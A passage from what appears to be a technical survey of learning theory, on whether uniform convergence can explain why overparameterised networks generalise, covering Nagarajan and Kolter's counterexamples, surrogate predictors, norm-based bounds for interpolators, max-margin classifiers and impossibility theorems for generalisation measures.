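They also extend the argument to bounds that give each function its own value. Such a bound must still cover the function's error on every typical sample, including $S'$, so for most training samples its value is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This result applies to the Occam bound, which also holds in a two-sided form with $\ln(2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$. If we round the weights so that each function has a finite description, a code fixed in advance needs nearly three bits per training example for most of the functions that training returns, while a list of the training labels would take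 only one. The Occam bound for the trained classifier is therefore vacuous.

If we set the noise weights to zero, the classifier still predicts well with the few weights left, and counting those weights gives a good bound. But the bound applies to this reduced classifier rather than the original, a limitation most compression bounds share.

### Two spheres

The linear example has a million dimensions of pure noise, and its training is unusually simple. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore looked for the same failure in an ordinarily trained ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. Its inputs were points with 1,000 coordinates, spread uniformly over two spheres centred on the origin, with one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.1. They trained the network on between about 4,000 and 65,000 points, in batches of 64, until it classified 99% of them with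 a margin of at least 10.

The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. Moving each training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and switching its label produces the bad sample. The new labels are correct, and the new points are again uniform on the two spheres, so the bad sample is as likely as the original training set. The network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points, although it had not been trained to do so.

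Two-dimensional slices through the network's decision boundary show why. Near a training point, the boundary bulges so far that the network assigns the matching point on the other sphere to the training point's class. Near random test points, the boundary usually runs between the spheres, as it should. The bulges cause few errors on new data because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart. Matching points on the two spheres are 0.1 apart, but a random new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.3 from the nearest of 65,000 others on that sphere.

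The dataset comes from earlier work by Gilmer and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. They found that small changes to test points on the spheres could cause errors. Nagarajan explains that this isn't enough for the argument about uniform convergence, which requires misclassified points that correspond to the training points and together look like an ordinary sample.

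The failure depends on the settings. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the bad sample perfectly. The failure was also weaker when the training set was too large relative to the network's width and the input dimension. Nagarajan and Kolter offer what they call a "(very) informal argument" that the problem remains when the spheres are far apart. The boundary may still have small irregularities, and one could place two other spheres inside them. A bound that must also hold for those spheres would then be vacuous. The argument seems plausible for bounds that assume little about the data, but it doesn't support the strongest part of the original claim, that even complete knowledge of the distribution doesn't help.

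They prove the failure for another kind of network, which is infinitely wide, uses exponential units and trains only its output weights. For this network, the number of noise dimensions only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$, so the failure doesn't require more dimensions than examples.

### Simple at large scale, irregular at small scale

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture from these examples that gradient descent on large networks generally finds functions that are simple at large scale but have many small irregularities. The simple part determines almost all predictions on new data. The irregularities depend on the particular training set and lie in regions where new inputs rarely fall, so they hardly affect the true error but can prevent uniform convergence.

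Under some conditions, very wide networks behave like linear models on a large set of random features. The conjecture is that the weights of such a network, as in the linear example, are the sum of a part that holds the general pattern and a part that holds leftovers from individual examples. This might explain why the good bounds in the literature apply to compressed or otherwise modified networks. Compression may remove the leftovers, and adding random noise to the weights may mask them.

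It is less clear how strong this effect is in networks trained on real images. In the linear example, the signed output is nine times as large for training examples as for new ones. On MNIST, Nagarajan and Kolter found that with a large training set the average margins on training and test images differed by much less than 10, the margin required in training. The difference shrank as $n^{-0.33}$. Real networks therefore seem to store less about individual examples than the linear model does, at least judging by the size of their scores.

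The proof also needs a transformation that turns the training set into an equally likely sample on which the network fails. Reversing the noise and moving points between spheres both do this, but it is hard to think of a similar transformation for photographs. Mirrored photographs are roughly as likely as the originals, but a good network would presumably classify most of them correctly. For MNIST, the growth of the norm bounds is evidence against those bounds, but it doesn't show that $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is large.

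### Good functions that look bad

In the random-label test, a network had no training errors but a true error of 90%. A useful bound has to protect against this kind of gap. The gap is reversed in the linear example and on the two spheres, where the function has a true error close to zero and does badly only on a sample it didn't train on.

Bartlett and Long's (2020) main objection to Nagarajan and Kolter's result, in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, is that guaranteeing a trained function is good only requires bad functions to be unlikely to do well on the training data. It doesn't matter if a good function sometimes does badly on a sample. They conclude that the result limits what we can learn from uniform convergence about *poor* accuracy, and they prove a different theorem about guarantees of good accuracy.

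A one-sided bound would limit $L_D(f)-L_T(f)$ rather than its absolute value. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that such a bound always exists if the algorithm generalises. Let $\mathcal S$ contain only the samples on which training returns a function with a true error of at most $\varepsilon$. Every function in $\mathcal H$ then has a true error of at most $\varepsilon$, and since no training error is negative, the one-sided gap is also at most $\varepsilon$ on every sample. In the worked example, this bound would be about 0.00004. Nagarajan and Kolter's method therefore can't show that one-sided uniform convergence fails. But the bound doesn't explain why the algorithm generalises, because we have to know that it does before we can choose $\mathcal S$.

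Zhou and colleagues also prove a version of the two-sided failure for linear regression with many irrelevant features. The labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so the best possible squared error is $\sigma^2$. For a broad family of algorithms that fit the training set exactly, the true error approaches this value. The training error is zero, so the gap also approaches $\sigma^2$. But flipping the signs of the irrelevant features gives an equally likely sample on which the learned function's error is at least about $4\sigma^2$. If no feature is relevant, for example, the function predicts $-y$ where the label is $y$, so each error is $2y$ and the average squared error is $4\sigma^2$. This differs from the true error by about $3\sigma^2$, so a two-sided bound must be at least about that large, which is too large to show that the algorithm is nearly optimal. Zhou and colleagues consider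 this "not a particularly concerning failure mode", for the same reason as Bartlett and Long.

Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that the theorem applies only to two-sided bounds. Their defence is that existing proofs limit the absolute difference between training error and true error, even when the final bound is one-sided, and Zhou and colleagues agree. The hardest case for this defence is PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided in form and concern a predictor with some randomness, such as a network with noise added to its weights. However, the inequality used to prove them limits a measure of distance between the two errors that is large whenever either is much larger than the other.

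Researchers have mainly used two methods to get a bound for the network without the noise. One, from Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, limits the noise according to the margin. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that bounds of this type are close to 1 in the linear example. The other method adds a term for how much the noise changes the error. For these bounds, they prove only that the value is at least about 0.22, which is far above the true error but well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so a bound of this type could still be informative. They suspect that no method can make PAC-Bayes bounds for ordinary networks strictly one-sided, but they don't prove it.

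### The claim that the theorem ended a research programme

In 2026, a commentator described the paper as the final blow to the attempt to explain deep learning with bounds on the generalisation gap. The theorem is a serious obstacle to one version of that attempt, which is to identify the functions that training tends to select and then prove two-sided uniform convergence over them. Many of the bounds published after the random-label experiments followed this plan. In the linear example, this plan can't succeed, however well we understand which functions the algorithm tends to select.

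But the paper's title says only that uniform convergence "may be" unable to explain generalisation. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their results don't rule out a uniform convergence explanation for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. They set this case aside because the puzzle is mainly about networks that generalise without explicit regularisation. In practice, many networks are trained with weight decay, which might suppress the irregularities that make uniform convergence fail. In his thesis two years later, Nagarajan still listed modified forms of uniform convergence among the options for future work.

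*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) accepts that two-sided uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor, and applies it instead to a substitute that closely imitates the predictor. The best compression bounds for image networks and language models also came after the theorem. They too avoid it by covering a modified network, so they don't refute it, but they show that the research programme continued. The commentator's verdict fits the spectral bounds better. The measurements on MNIST damaged those bounds at least as much as the theorem did, because a bound that grows with more data fails as an explanation whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

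## Repairs to uniform convergence: surrogate predictors and zero-error restrictions

In the linear classifier with a million noise dimensions, the noise weights prevent uniform convergence but hardly affect predictions on new examples. We could therefore prove uniform convergence for the classifier without its noise weights, then show that putting them back changes little. We could also keep the noise weights and seek a guarantee only for functions that fit the training set. This excludes the good functions that happen to do badly on the sample, which made the two-sided bound fail.

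### A nearby predictor

In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy take the first approach and call the nearby predictor a surrogate. If $h$ is the learned function and $Q$ the surrogate, then

$$\mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_S(h)] = \mathbb E[L_D(h)-L_D(Q)] + \mathbb E[L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)] + \mathbb E[L_S(Q)-L_S(h)].$$

The middle term is the surrogate's generalisation gap, which uniform convergence can bound if the set of possible surrogates is small enough. The other two terms measure how much $h$ and $Q$ differ in true error and in training error. The equation holds for any $Q$, but how useful the resulting bound is depends on the choice of $Q$.

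For the linear classifier, we can get a surrogate by setting the noise weights to zero. This surrogate makes no mistakes on training data or new data, so the last two terms are zero and the first is the original classifier's true error, about 0.00004. The decomposition gives the right answer, but uniform convergence contributes nothing to it. The signal weights are the same for every training sample, so there is only one possible surrogate, and a guarantee for a set of one function is trivial. Bounding the first term takes the same calculation we already used to find the true error.

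Conditioning is a more general way to construct a surrogate. We keep some of the information in the training sample, redraw the rest at random and retrain. The surrogate is the resulting distribution over functions, and its error is the average error of those functions. Since the redrawn samples have the same distribution as the original, the surrogate has the same expected true error as $h$, so the first term is zero.

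Negrea and colleagues apply this to an artificial learner much like Nagarajan's, but for strings of bits. It is wrong only on inverted copies of its training strings, with every 0 and 1 swapped. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, its true error is below $10^{-27}$, but two-sided uniform convergence fails for the same reason as before. The surrogate keeps all but the first 20 bits of each training string and redraws those 20 at random. It then gets an inverted training string wrong only if the redrawn bits happen to match the originals, which has a probability of about one in a million. Uniform convergence now holds for the surrogates, and the resulting bound on the original learner's expected error is about 1.4%, which is far weaker than the direct calculation but not vacuous.

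The surrogate is useful only if it depends on some, but not all, of the information in the training sample. If no information is removed, the surrogate is the original function $h$ and we have gained nothing. Removing all of it gives the same surrogate for every sample, which makes uniform convergence trivial, but the surrogate's expected training error then equals the true error of $h$, which is the quantity we wanted to bound.

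Negrea and colleagues also construct a surrogate by removing noise from the labels. They do this for linear regression with more features than training examples, where the labels are $y=\langle w^*,x\rangle$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Many weight vectors fit such data exactly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest, called the minimum-norm interpolator. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler had shown that its squared error on new data can approach $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible, even though it fits all the noise, which is called benign overfitting. The surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator for the same inputs with noise-free labels.

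Under the conditions for benign overfitting, uniform convergence holds for these surrogates, and their own gap tends to zero. The whole gap of $\sigma^2$ comes from the last term, because the surrogate doesn't fit the noise and so has a training error of about $\sigma^2$ on the actual labels. Bounding the first term, the harm done by fitting the noise, takes a separate argument about the features. Uniform convergence therefore explains why the noise-free fit is good, but not the puzzling part, which is why fitting the noise is harmless.

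The surrogate method gives a bound for the original predictor, which most compression bounds don't. But Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that only part of the explanation uses uniform convergence. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* that the regression argument doesn't identify a small norm as the reason for good generalisation, or predict how well other interpolators with small norms would generalise.

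### Interpolators with small norms

Zhou and colleagues showed that two-sided uniform convergence fails for the regression problem with many irrelevant features, but the problem also allows a positive result. A few features have variance 1 and determine the label up to noise. The many others, called junk features, have a total variance of $\lambda$ and are unrelated to the label. The minimum-norm interpolator uses its junk weights to fit the label noise. As in the linear classifier, these weights hardly affect predictions on new examples. Its weights on the useful features are the same as in ridge regression with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector. If $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $n$, the true error approaches $\sigma^2$.

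The obvious set for a uniform convergence argument is a norm ball, which contains all weight vectors up to a given length. The ball includes the interpolator only if its squared radius is at least about $\sigma^2n/\lambda$. The features' sample variances also differ from their true variances, by an amount that shrinks only as $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. The largest gap in the ball scales as the product of these two quantities, so it grows as $\sqrt{n/\lambda}$. The bound therefore gets worse with more data, like the spectral bounds on MNIST.

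Zhou and colleagues then consider only the weight vectors in the ball that fit the training set exactly. This set depends on the sample, unlike the sets in the theorem of Nagarajan and Kolter. But the idea is a classical one, and the bound for finite classes without a square root already used it. If the ball's radius is $\alpha$ times the smallest norm that fits the data, the largest true error among these interpolators approaches

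$$\alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

An interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has an error of at most about $1.21\sigma^2$.

The factor $\alpha^2$ arises because the minimum-norm interpolator makes the same predictions on the training set after we add a vector orthogonal to all the training inputs. The added vector can have a squared length of up to $(\alpha^2-1)\sigma^2n/\lambda$ before the sum leaves the ball, and each unit of squared length can raise the true error by about $\lambda/n$. The error can therefore rise from $\sigma^2$ to $\alpha^2\sigma^2$.

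Neither a small norm nor zero training error guarantees a small gap here. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) study linear classifiers that fit the training set (interpolators) when there are far more dimensions than examples. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of these interpolators have nearly the same true error. In a wide range of settings, gradient descent finds interpolators with lower error than this. An earlier analysis concluded that good interpolators are abundant, but Chen and El Alaoui point out that it implicitly assumed a signal that grows stronger with the dimension.

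### The Gaussian-width bound

Koehler and colleagues extend the result on junk features to Gaussian inputs with any covariance and to any bounded set $K$ of weight vectors. They measure the set by its Gaussian width,

$$W(K)=\mathbb E_x\left[\sup_{w\in K}|\langle w,x\rangle|\right],$$

which is the largest output that any weight vector in $K$ gives on a random input, averaged over inputs. Leaving out smaller terms, they prove that with high probability every $w$ in $K$ that fits the training set exactly satisfies

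$$L_D(w)\le\frac{W(K)^2}{n}.$$

The proof uses a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes to replace the matrix of training inputs with a single Gaussian vector $g$. The requirement that $w$ fit every example then becomes approximately $L_D(w)\le\langle g,w-w^*\rangle^2/n$, and the Gaussian width bounds the right-hand side.

For a norm ball of radius $B$, the bound is about $B^2\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2/n$. A general theorem by Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari had already implied the same bound with an extra factor of $200{,}000\log^3 n$. That factor matters here because the correct answer is $\sigma^2$ itself, so even an extra factor of 2 would prevent a proof that the predictor is nearly optimal. For most purposes, such factors only affect how much data we need.

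The bound also needs an estimate of the smallest norm that fits the data. Koehler and colleagues allow a few directions with large variance, far fewer than $n$, and spread the remaining variance $T$ over many more than $n$ directions. The smallest norm is then at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$, which gives

$$L_D(\hat w)\le\left(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{T/n}\right)^2$$

for the minimum-norm interpolator $\hat w$. If the second term in the brackets vanishes as $n$ grows, the error approaches $\sigma^2$. This recovers benign overfitting under slightly more general conditions than in the original theorem.

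The bound passes a version of the random-label test. Suppose we replace labels of total variance $v$ with pure noise of the same variance. The squared norm needed to fit them rises from about $\sigma^2n/T$ to $vn/T$, so the bound rises from $\sigma^2$ to $v$, which is the error of always predicting zero. No predictor can do better on pure noise. The radius of the ball depends on the labels, so the bound can be tight for both datasets.

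Koehler and colleagues also apply their theorem to interpolators that minimise the sum of the absolute weights. They prove that these interpolators can approach the best possible error despite label noise, but the number of features must grow faster than exponentially with $n$.

In practice, training rarely reaches a squared error of exactly zero. Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extend the bound to any training error. For Gaussian linear regression, and again leaving out smaller terms, it becomes

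$$L_D(w)\le\left(\sqrt{L_S(w)}+\frac{W(K)}{\sqrt n}\right)^2.$$

This also shows why a bound on the gap over the whole ball is so large. If $W(K)/\sqrt n=1$, an interpolator has a true error of at most 1. But the bound must also cover functions that training would never select, such as one with a training error of 100, whose true error may be 121, a gap of 21.

### An exact comparison with random features

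Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, test the zero-error restriction on a model closer to a neural network. It has one hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only the output weights. They derive exact formulas for the largest gap in a norm ball, the largest true error among the interpolators in the ball, and the true error of the minimum-norm interpolator. The ball's squared radius is 1.5 times the minimum needed to fit the data.

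The table shows how these quantities change with $r$, the number of training examples per input dimension, when there are very many hidden units. The last column excludes the variance of the label noise, since no predictor can avoid that part of the error.

| Quantity | No label noise | With label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in the ball | $r^{-1/2}$ | $r^{1/2}$ |
| Largest error among interpolators in the ball | $r^{-1}$ | constant |
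| Error of the minimum-norm interpolator | $r^{-2}$ | $r^{-1}$ |

When labels are noisy, ten times as much data therefore makes the bound for the whole ball about three times larger, while the avoidable error falls by a factor of ten. Restricting the ball to interpolators stops the bound from growing, but the bound still doesn't approach the best possible error. Even without noise, it falls more slowly than the error.

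Koehler and colleagues point out that the size of the ball may explain the constant in the noisy case. With junk features, a ball with 1.5 times the minimum squared norm also gives $1.5\sigma^2$ rather than $\sigma^2$, however much data there is. The difference might vanish for smaller balls. But a ball of exactly the minimum size contains only one interpolator, so a bound over that ball would only restate the interpolator's error without explaining it.

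Both bounds correctly predict that more hidden units lower the error, which several norm measures for trained networks failed to do. Yang and colleagues got the rates in the table from numerical fits to their formulas, which depend on two technical assumptions about random matrices that they didn't prove.

### Classifiers with nearly the largest margin

For classification, the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator is the classifier with the largest margin among those with weight vectors of length 1. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) analyses this classifier in a linear problem much like that of Nagarajan and Kolter. The signal has size 1 in a fixed direction, and the other dimensions contain only noise. The paper's approximate formulas can be applied to a case with 1,000 dimensions per training example and a noise variance of 0.004 in each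 dimension.

A classifier that uses only the signal has a margin of 1 on every example, while one that only memorises the training noise has a margin of about 2 on the training set. Combining the two gives the largest margin. The table compares this combination with the noise part alone and with a version whose signal weight is reversed.

| Classifier | Training margin | Share of the largest margin | Signed output on new examples, give or take 0.06 | True error |
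|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 2.24 | 100% | 0.45 | about 0% |
| Noise part only | 2.00 | 89% | 0 | 50% |
| Signal weight reversed | 1.34 | 60% | −0.45 | about 100% |

All three fit the training set perfectly. The classifier with the largest margin gets most of that margin from memorised noise, but its small signal weight is enough to classify new examples. We can be sure that a classifier uses the signal at all only if its margin is more than 89% of the largest. Glasgow and colleagues prove that every classifier with a margin close enough to the maximum has a small true error if the dimension is large enough and the noise per dimension is small enough.

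They also prove that one-sided uniform convergence fails here, which Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem couldn't show. Their proof assumes that the bound must work for at least two distributions, with opposite signal directions, because the learner doesn't know the direction in advance. The set of functions must then include what training returns for either direction. If we reverse the signal in the training inputs but keep the noise and the labels, training returns the classifier in the last row. This classifier fits the original training set but is wrong on almost all new data, so, unlike the earlier counterexample, it is the kind of function that Bartlett and Long said a bound must rule out.

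The example also shows that the zero-error restriction needs a strict limit on the norm. The reversed classifier's weight vector is only 1.67 times as long as the shortest one that reaches the same margin. In the regression problem with junk features, an interpolator whose norm exceeded the minimum by the same factor would have an error of at most $2.8\sigma^2$, but the reversed classifier is wrong almost everywhere.

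Standard margin bounds, which are proportional to $1/\gamma$ or $1/\gamma^2$ for a margin of $\gamma$, can't capture such a sudden change. A valid bound must be about 1 for the reversed classifier, so at the largest margin it is still at least 0.6 or 0.36 respectively, although the true error is almost zero. The theorem for nearly maximal margins avoids this problem because it doesn't cover smaller ones. Glasgow and colleagues don't regard it as a uniform convergence result, but it does cover every function in a set that depends on the sample, much like the results for interpolators with small norms.

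### Results for trained hidden layers

The linear and random-feature results don't cover networks that learn their hidden weights. Glasgow and colleagues prove a similar theorem for one such network, with a single hidden layer and fixed output weights. The label depends on which of two perpendicular lines the signal lies along, so no linear classifier can solve the task. The hidden units compute $\max(0,z)^h$ with $h$ between 1 and 2. The result depends on $\kappa$, the number of examples divided by the total variance of the noise. Networks with nearly the largest margin generalise when $\kappa$ is above $2^{1+2/h}-4$, while one-sided uniform convergence fails when $\kappa$ is below 4. When $h=1.5$, both happen for $\kappa$ between about 1.04 and 4. For ordinary ReLU units, $h=1$ and both thresholds are 4, so the theorem gives no case where such networks generalise without uniform convergence.

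As far as Glasgow and colleagues knew, this was the first proof of generalisation for a neural network that doesn't behave like a linear model, in a setting where uniform convergence provably fails. However, the proof assumes that training finds a network with nearly the largest possible margin, which gradient descent may not do.

The regression bounds also extend to some nonlinear models. *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) drops the assumption that the labels really come from a linear rule. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, cover networks of the form

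$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\max(\langle w,x\rangle-b_i,\,0),$$

even when training adjusts all the weights. But every hidden unit in this network uses the same direction $w$, so the output depends on a single projection of the input.

These regression bounds also require Gaussian inputs, and the same paper gives a non-Gaussian example where they would fail. One feature $x_1$ is Gaussian and the label is $(1+|x_1|)^2$. The junk features are Gaussian noise multiplied by $1+|x_1|$, so they are uncorrelated with $x_1$ but not independent of it. The Gaussian theory, applied using only the covariances, would bound the squared error of the minimum-norm interpolator by about 12.9. This bound would be false, because every linear predictor without a constant term has an error of at least about 19.6 on this distribution. A different bound, which gives less weight to examples with large junk features, does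 hold.

Koehler and colleagues nevertheless expect a version of their bound to hold for many other input distributions. They call extending it to deep networks an open challenge. The norm of the weights is the right measure of complexity for linear regression, and we can calculate how large that norm must be to fit the data. We don't yet know which measure should replace it for a deep network.

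## What a bound can know from the training set and the learned function

Nobody knows the right complexity measure for a deep network, but we can still ask how good the best possible one could be. Suppose a formula can use every detail of the learned function, and perhaps the training set too, and can be proved by any method. Two theorems show that it must still sometimes be far from the truth. In both proofs, the formula has the same inputs in two situations and so gives the same answer, but the learned function does well in one and badly in the other.

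### One learned function, two distributions

Bartlett and Long study the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression, where overfitting can be benign. The known conditions for benign overfitting involve the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which measure how much the inputs vary in different directions. A learner doesn't know these eigenvalues and, when overfitting is benign, can estimate them only very poorly from the sample. So they ask whether a bound could work without the eigenvalues.

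They consider bounds on the excess risk, which is the true error minus the lowest error that any function can reach, $L_D^*$. Such a bound has the form

$$L_D(h)-L_D^* \le b(h,n,\delta),$$

and must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every distribution with tails no heavier than a standard Gaussian's. The learned function $h$ includes all the weights, so $b$ can use any norm of them. It can also be designed specially for the minimum-norm interpolator, since the theorem concerns no other algorithm.

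The bound must meet one mild condition. For the same $h$, increasing the sample size by up to a factor of two may multiply the bound by at most a constant $c$. Most bounds meet this easily, including the spectral bounds that grew with more data on MNIST. Those grew because the weights changed, and for fixed weights they fall as $1/\sqrt n$.

The proof compares two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. For $n=1{,}000$, the inputs in $P$ are Gaussian vectors with about 920,000 coordinates. They vary noticeably in one direction and only slightly in all the others. These many low-variance directions absorb the label noise, as the junk features did in the earlier regression problem, so the excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.

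$Q$ is uniform over 2,000 inputs drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. Each time an input occurs, its label has fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In a training set of about 1,386 examples from $Q$, on average 1,000 of the inputs don't appear, 693 appear once and 307 appear more than once. If an input appears with several labels, the minimum-norm solution fits their average. Training therefore gives the same function as it would on about 1,000 distinct inputs, each paired with the average of its labels.

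Bartlett and Long make the labels in $P$ averages of the same kind, with the same frequencies. About 1,000 examples from $P$ then lead to exactly the same distribution of learned functions as about 1,386 examples from $Q$. (For an exact match, both sample sizes have to vary randomly in a particular way.)

But these functions do badly on $Q$. About 35% of new examples from $Q$ have an input that appeared exactly once in training. For such an input, the function outputs the training label, including its noise, and the new label has noise of its own. The squared error is therefore $2\sigma^2$ on average, while the best possible is $\sigma^2$. The excess risk on $Q$ is then at least about $0.35\sigma^2$, however large $n$ is.

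A valid bound must be at least this large for most functions learned from 1,386 examples of $Q$. Training on 1,000 examples of $P$ produces the same functions, so the condition on sample size implies that the bound for $P$ is at least $0.35\sigma^2/c$. The bound stays above a constant as $n$ grows, while the true excess risk on $P$ shrinks to zero.

The theorem guarantees this for most sample sizes, with probability at least 1/2 over the training set. The number of different inputs in a sample from $Q$ varies by a few dozen around 1,000, and the argument limits the bound only on average over these sizes, so the bound could be small at a few of them. These exceptions make up a share of at most order $1/\ln(1/\delta)$ of the sizes between consecutive square numbers.

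Bartlett and Long explain that fitting noise can be benign only if new inputs hardly ever coincide with training inputs. We can't determine from the learned function alone whether they will coincide.

### Using the training error

The training set is enough to distinguish $Q$ from $P$, because half of the training examples from $Q$ share their input with another example and none from $P$ do. The learned function can't fit two different labels for the same input, so its training error is about $0.28\sigma^2$ on $Q$ and zero on $P$. A formula that also used the training error could distinguish the two cases.

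Koehler and colleagues make this point in defence of their own bound. The bound covers only functions with zero training error, and Bartlett and Long's theorem does not apply to bounds that use this information. They also note that they bound the generalisation gap, whereas the theorem concerns excess risk. For an interpolator on $P$, both the gap and their bound approach the variance of the label noise. To turn their bound into a tight bound on excess risk, we would have to know the noise variance and subtract it.

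A bound can also avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs have a continuous distribution, which rules out $Q$. Koehler and colleagues, for example, assume Gaussian inputs. The theorem therefore allows good bounds for interpolators, but only with more information or stronger assumptions.

### Estimability

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, let the formula use the whole training set as well as the learned function, but the same formula must work for every learning algorithm. They consider realisable distributions, where some function in the class $\mathcal F$ has zero true error. This makes their negative results stronger, since a formula that fails on noise-free data can't work for all data.

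They call $\mathcal F$ estimable with accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ if there is a formula $E$ such that, for every algorithm $A$ and every realisable distribution $D$,

$$\big|E(A(S),S)-L_D(A(S))\big| < \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over samples $S$ of size $n$. The formula may depend on $\mathcal F$ but not on $A$ or $D$.

Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is tight for every algorithm and every realisable distribution. For a class, having such a bound is nearly the same as being estimable. Adding $\varepsilon$ to an estimate with accuracy $\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound that is at most $2\varepsilon$ too high. Conversely, a bound that is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true error is an estimate with accuracy $\varepsilon$, so a class that isn't estimable has no uniformly tight bound.

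### A proof with a constant algorithm

A bound that is valid for every algorithm must be loose for at least one. To see why, let $C(f,S)$ be a bound on the generalisation gap, and ignore the small probability that it fails. We can use this bound to define a learning algorithm that returns the function with the smallest $C$ among all those in $\mathcal F$ that fit the training set.

The correct function $f^*$ also fits the training set, so the returned function $\hat f$ has a bound no larger than that of $f^*$. As $\hat f$ has no training errors, its true error is at most

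$$C(\hat f,S)\le C(f^*,S).$$

No algorithm can learn every function in a large enough class from $n$ examples. Therefore, for some correct function $f^*$, our algorithm is likely to have a true error above some $\alpha$, so $C(f^*,S)$ is also above $\alpha$.

An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns this $f^*$ has zero training error and zero true error, but the bound on the gap between them is above $\alpha$. The bound has to be this large because another algorithm could return a bad function given the same training set, and we used $C$ to choose that function.

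### Arbitrary labels for a fixed set of images

Gastpar and colleagues prove in their main theorems that the failure extends beyond a single constant algorithm to many combinations of algorithm and distribution. They illustrate this with a fixed set of natural images that can be labelled in any way.

Take 10,000 images and toss a coin for each to give it one of two labels. The distribution is uniform over these images, and the training set consists of 5,000 random draws. Because some images come up more than once, about 6,065 never appear. Compare two algorithms:

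- The first returns the correct labelling of all 10,000 images. It can do this because it has a built-in preference for that labelling, which it returns whenever the training set agrees with it. Its true error is zero.
- The other picks a labelling at random from all those that fit the training set. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its true error is about 30%.

Both algorithms return a labelling that agrees with the training set and whose labels for the unseen images are independent coin tosses. The training set and the returned function therefore have the same joint distribution for both algorithms, and any estimate computed from them also has the same distribution for both. No estimate can be less than 15 percentage points from both 0 and 30%, so for at least one of the algorithms the estimate must be wrong by about 15 points or more at least half the time. With ten classes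 instead of two, the random labelling has an error of about 55%, and the unavoidable inaccuracy rises to about 27 points.

The counting argument behind "no free lunch" theorems explains why the random labelling fails on unseen images. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version with $d$ inputs and $k$ possible labels, where we have observed the labels of $m$ inputs. Exactly $k^{d-m}$ functions fit the observations, and each label occurs equally often among them at every unobserved input. So unless we prefer some functions over others, we can't infer anything about the remaining labels from the training labels.

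Theorem 1 of Gastpar and colleagues generalises the comparison. It takes a finite collection of distributions $D_1,\dots,D_T$, where a function $f_i$ in $\mathcal F$ gives the correct labels for $D_i$. We choose one of these distributions at random and draw $n$ examples from it. Suppose that every algorithm then has a true error of at least $\alpha$ with probability greater than $\beta$. For any formula $E$ and any $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, at least one of these statements is false:

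1. When the algorithm returns the correct function, $E$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error (zero) with probability at least $1-\gamma$.
2. When the algorithm picks at random among the functions that fit the sample, $E$ is within $\alpha-\varepsilon$ of the true error with probability at least $1-\beta+\gamma$.

The random choice gives more weight to functions whose distributions make the sample more likely. If the distributions differ only in their labels, the weights are equal. Setting $\varepsilon=\alpha/2$ and $\gamma=\beta/2$ shows that $\mathcal F$ isn't estimable with accuracy $\alpha/2$ and failure probability $\beta/2$.

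Theorem 2 applies this to a class of two-valued functions with a large VC dimension $d$. Such a class can produce all $2^d$ labellings of some set of $d$ points, which take the place of the images. A sample of $n$ examples leaves at least $d-n$ points unseen, and any algorithm gets about half of those wrong on average. So for $n\le d/2$, up to terms that vanish as $d$ grows, no formula can have an accuracy better than

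$$\frac{d-n}{4d}$$

with a failure probability below about 1/2. At $n=d/2$ this is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. (The image example gives 15 because it takes repeated draws into account.) With far fewer examples than $d$, the limit approaches 1/4.

### The labellings that matter

Theorem 2 gives all labellings equal weight, and nearly all of them look random, but an Occam bound can be tight for the few that don't. Suppose a rule with a 500-bit description fits all 5,000 training examples from the image set. At 99% confidence, its true error is at most 7%, whichever algorithm found it and however the other images are labelled. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because fewer than one in $2^{9{,}000}$ labellings has such a short description.

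For almost all other labellings, a valid bound must allow for an error of about 30%, so it is loose when the returned labelling is correct. But an algorithm that correctly returns thousands of labels chosen by coin toss, without having seen them, must have had them built in. It seems to matter little if a theory of learning can't give a tight bound for this algorithm. The theorem doesn't show that a bound must also be loose for networks trained on real labels, which would matter more.

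Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that any particular bound is loose for any particular combination of algorithm and distribution, but they think it partly explains why Jiang and colleagues found so many published bounds to be loose. This explanation is doubtful, because those experiments used correctly labelled photographs and standard training methods, while the theorem averages over all possible labels.

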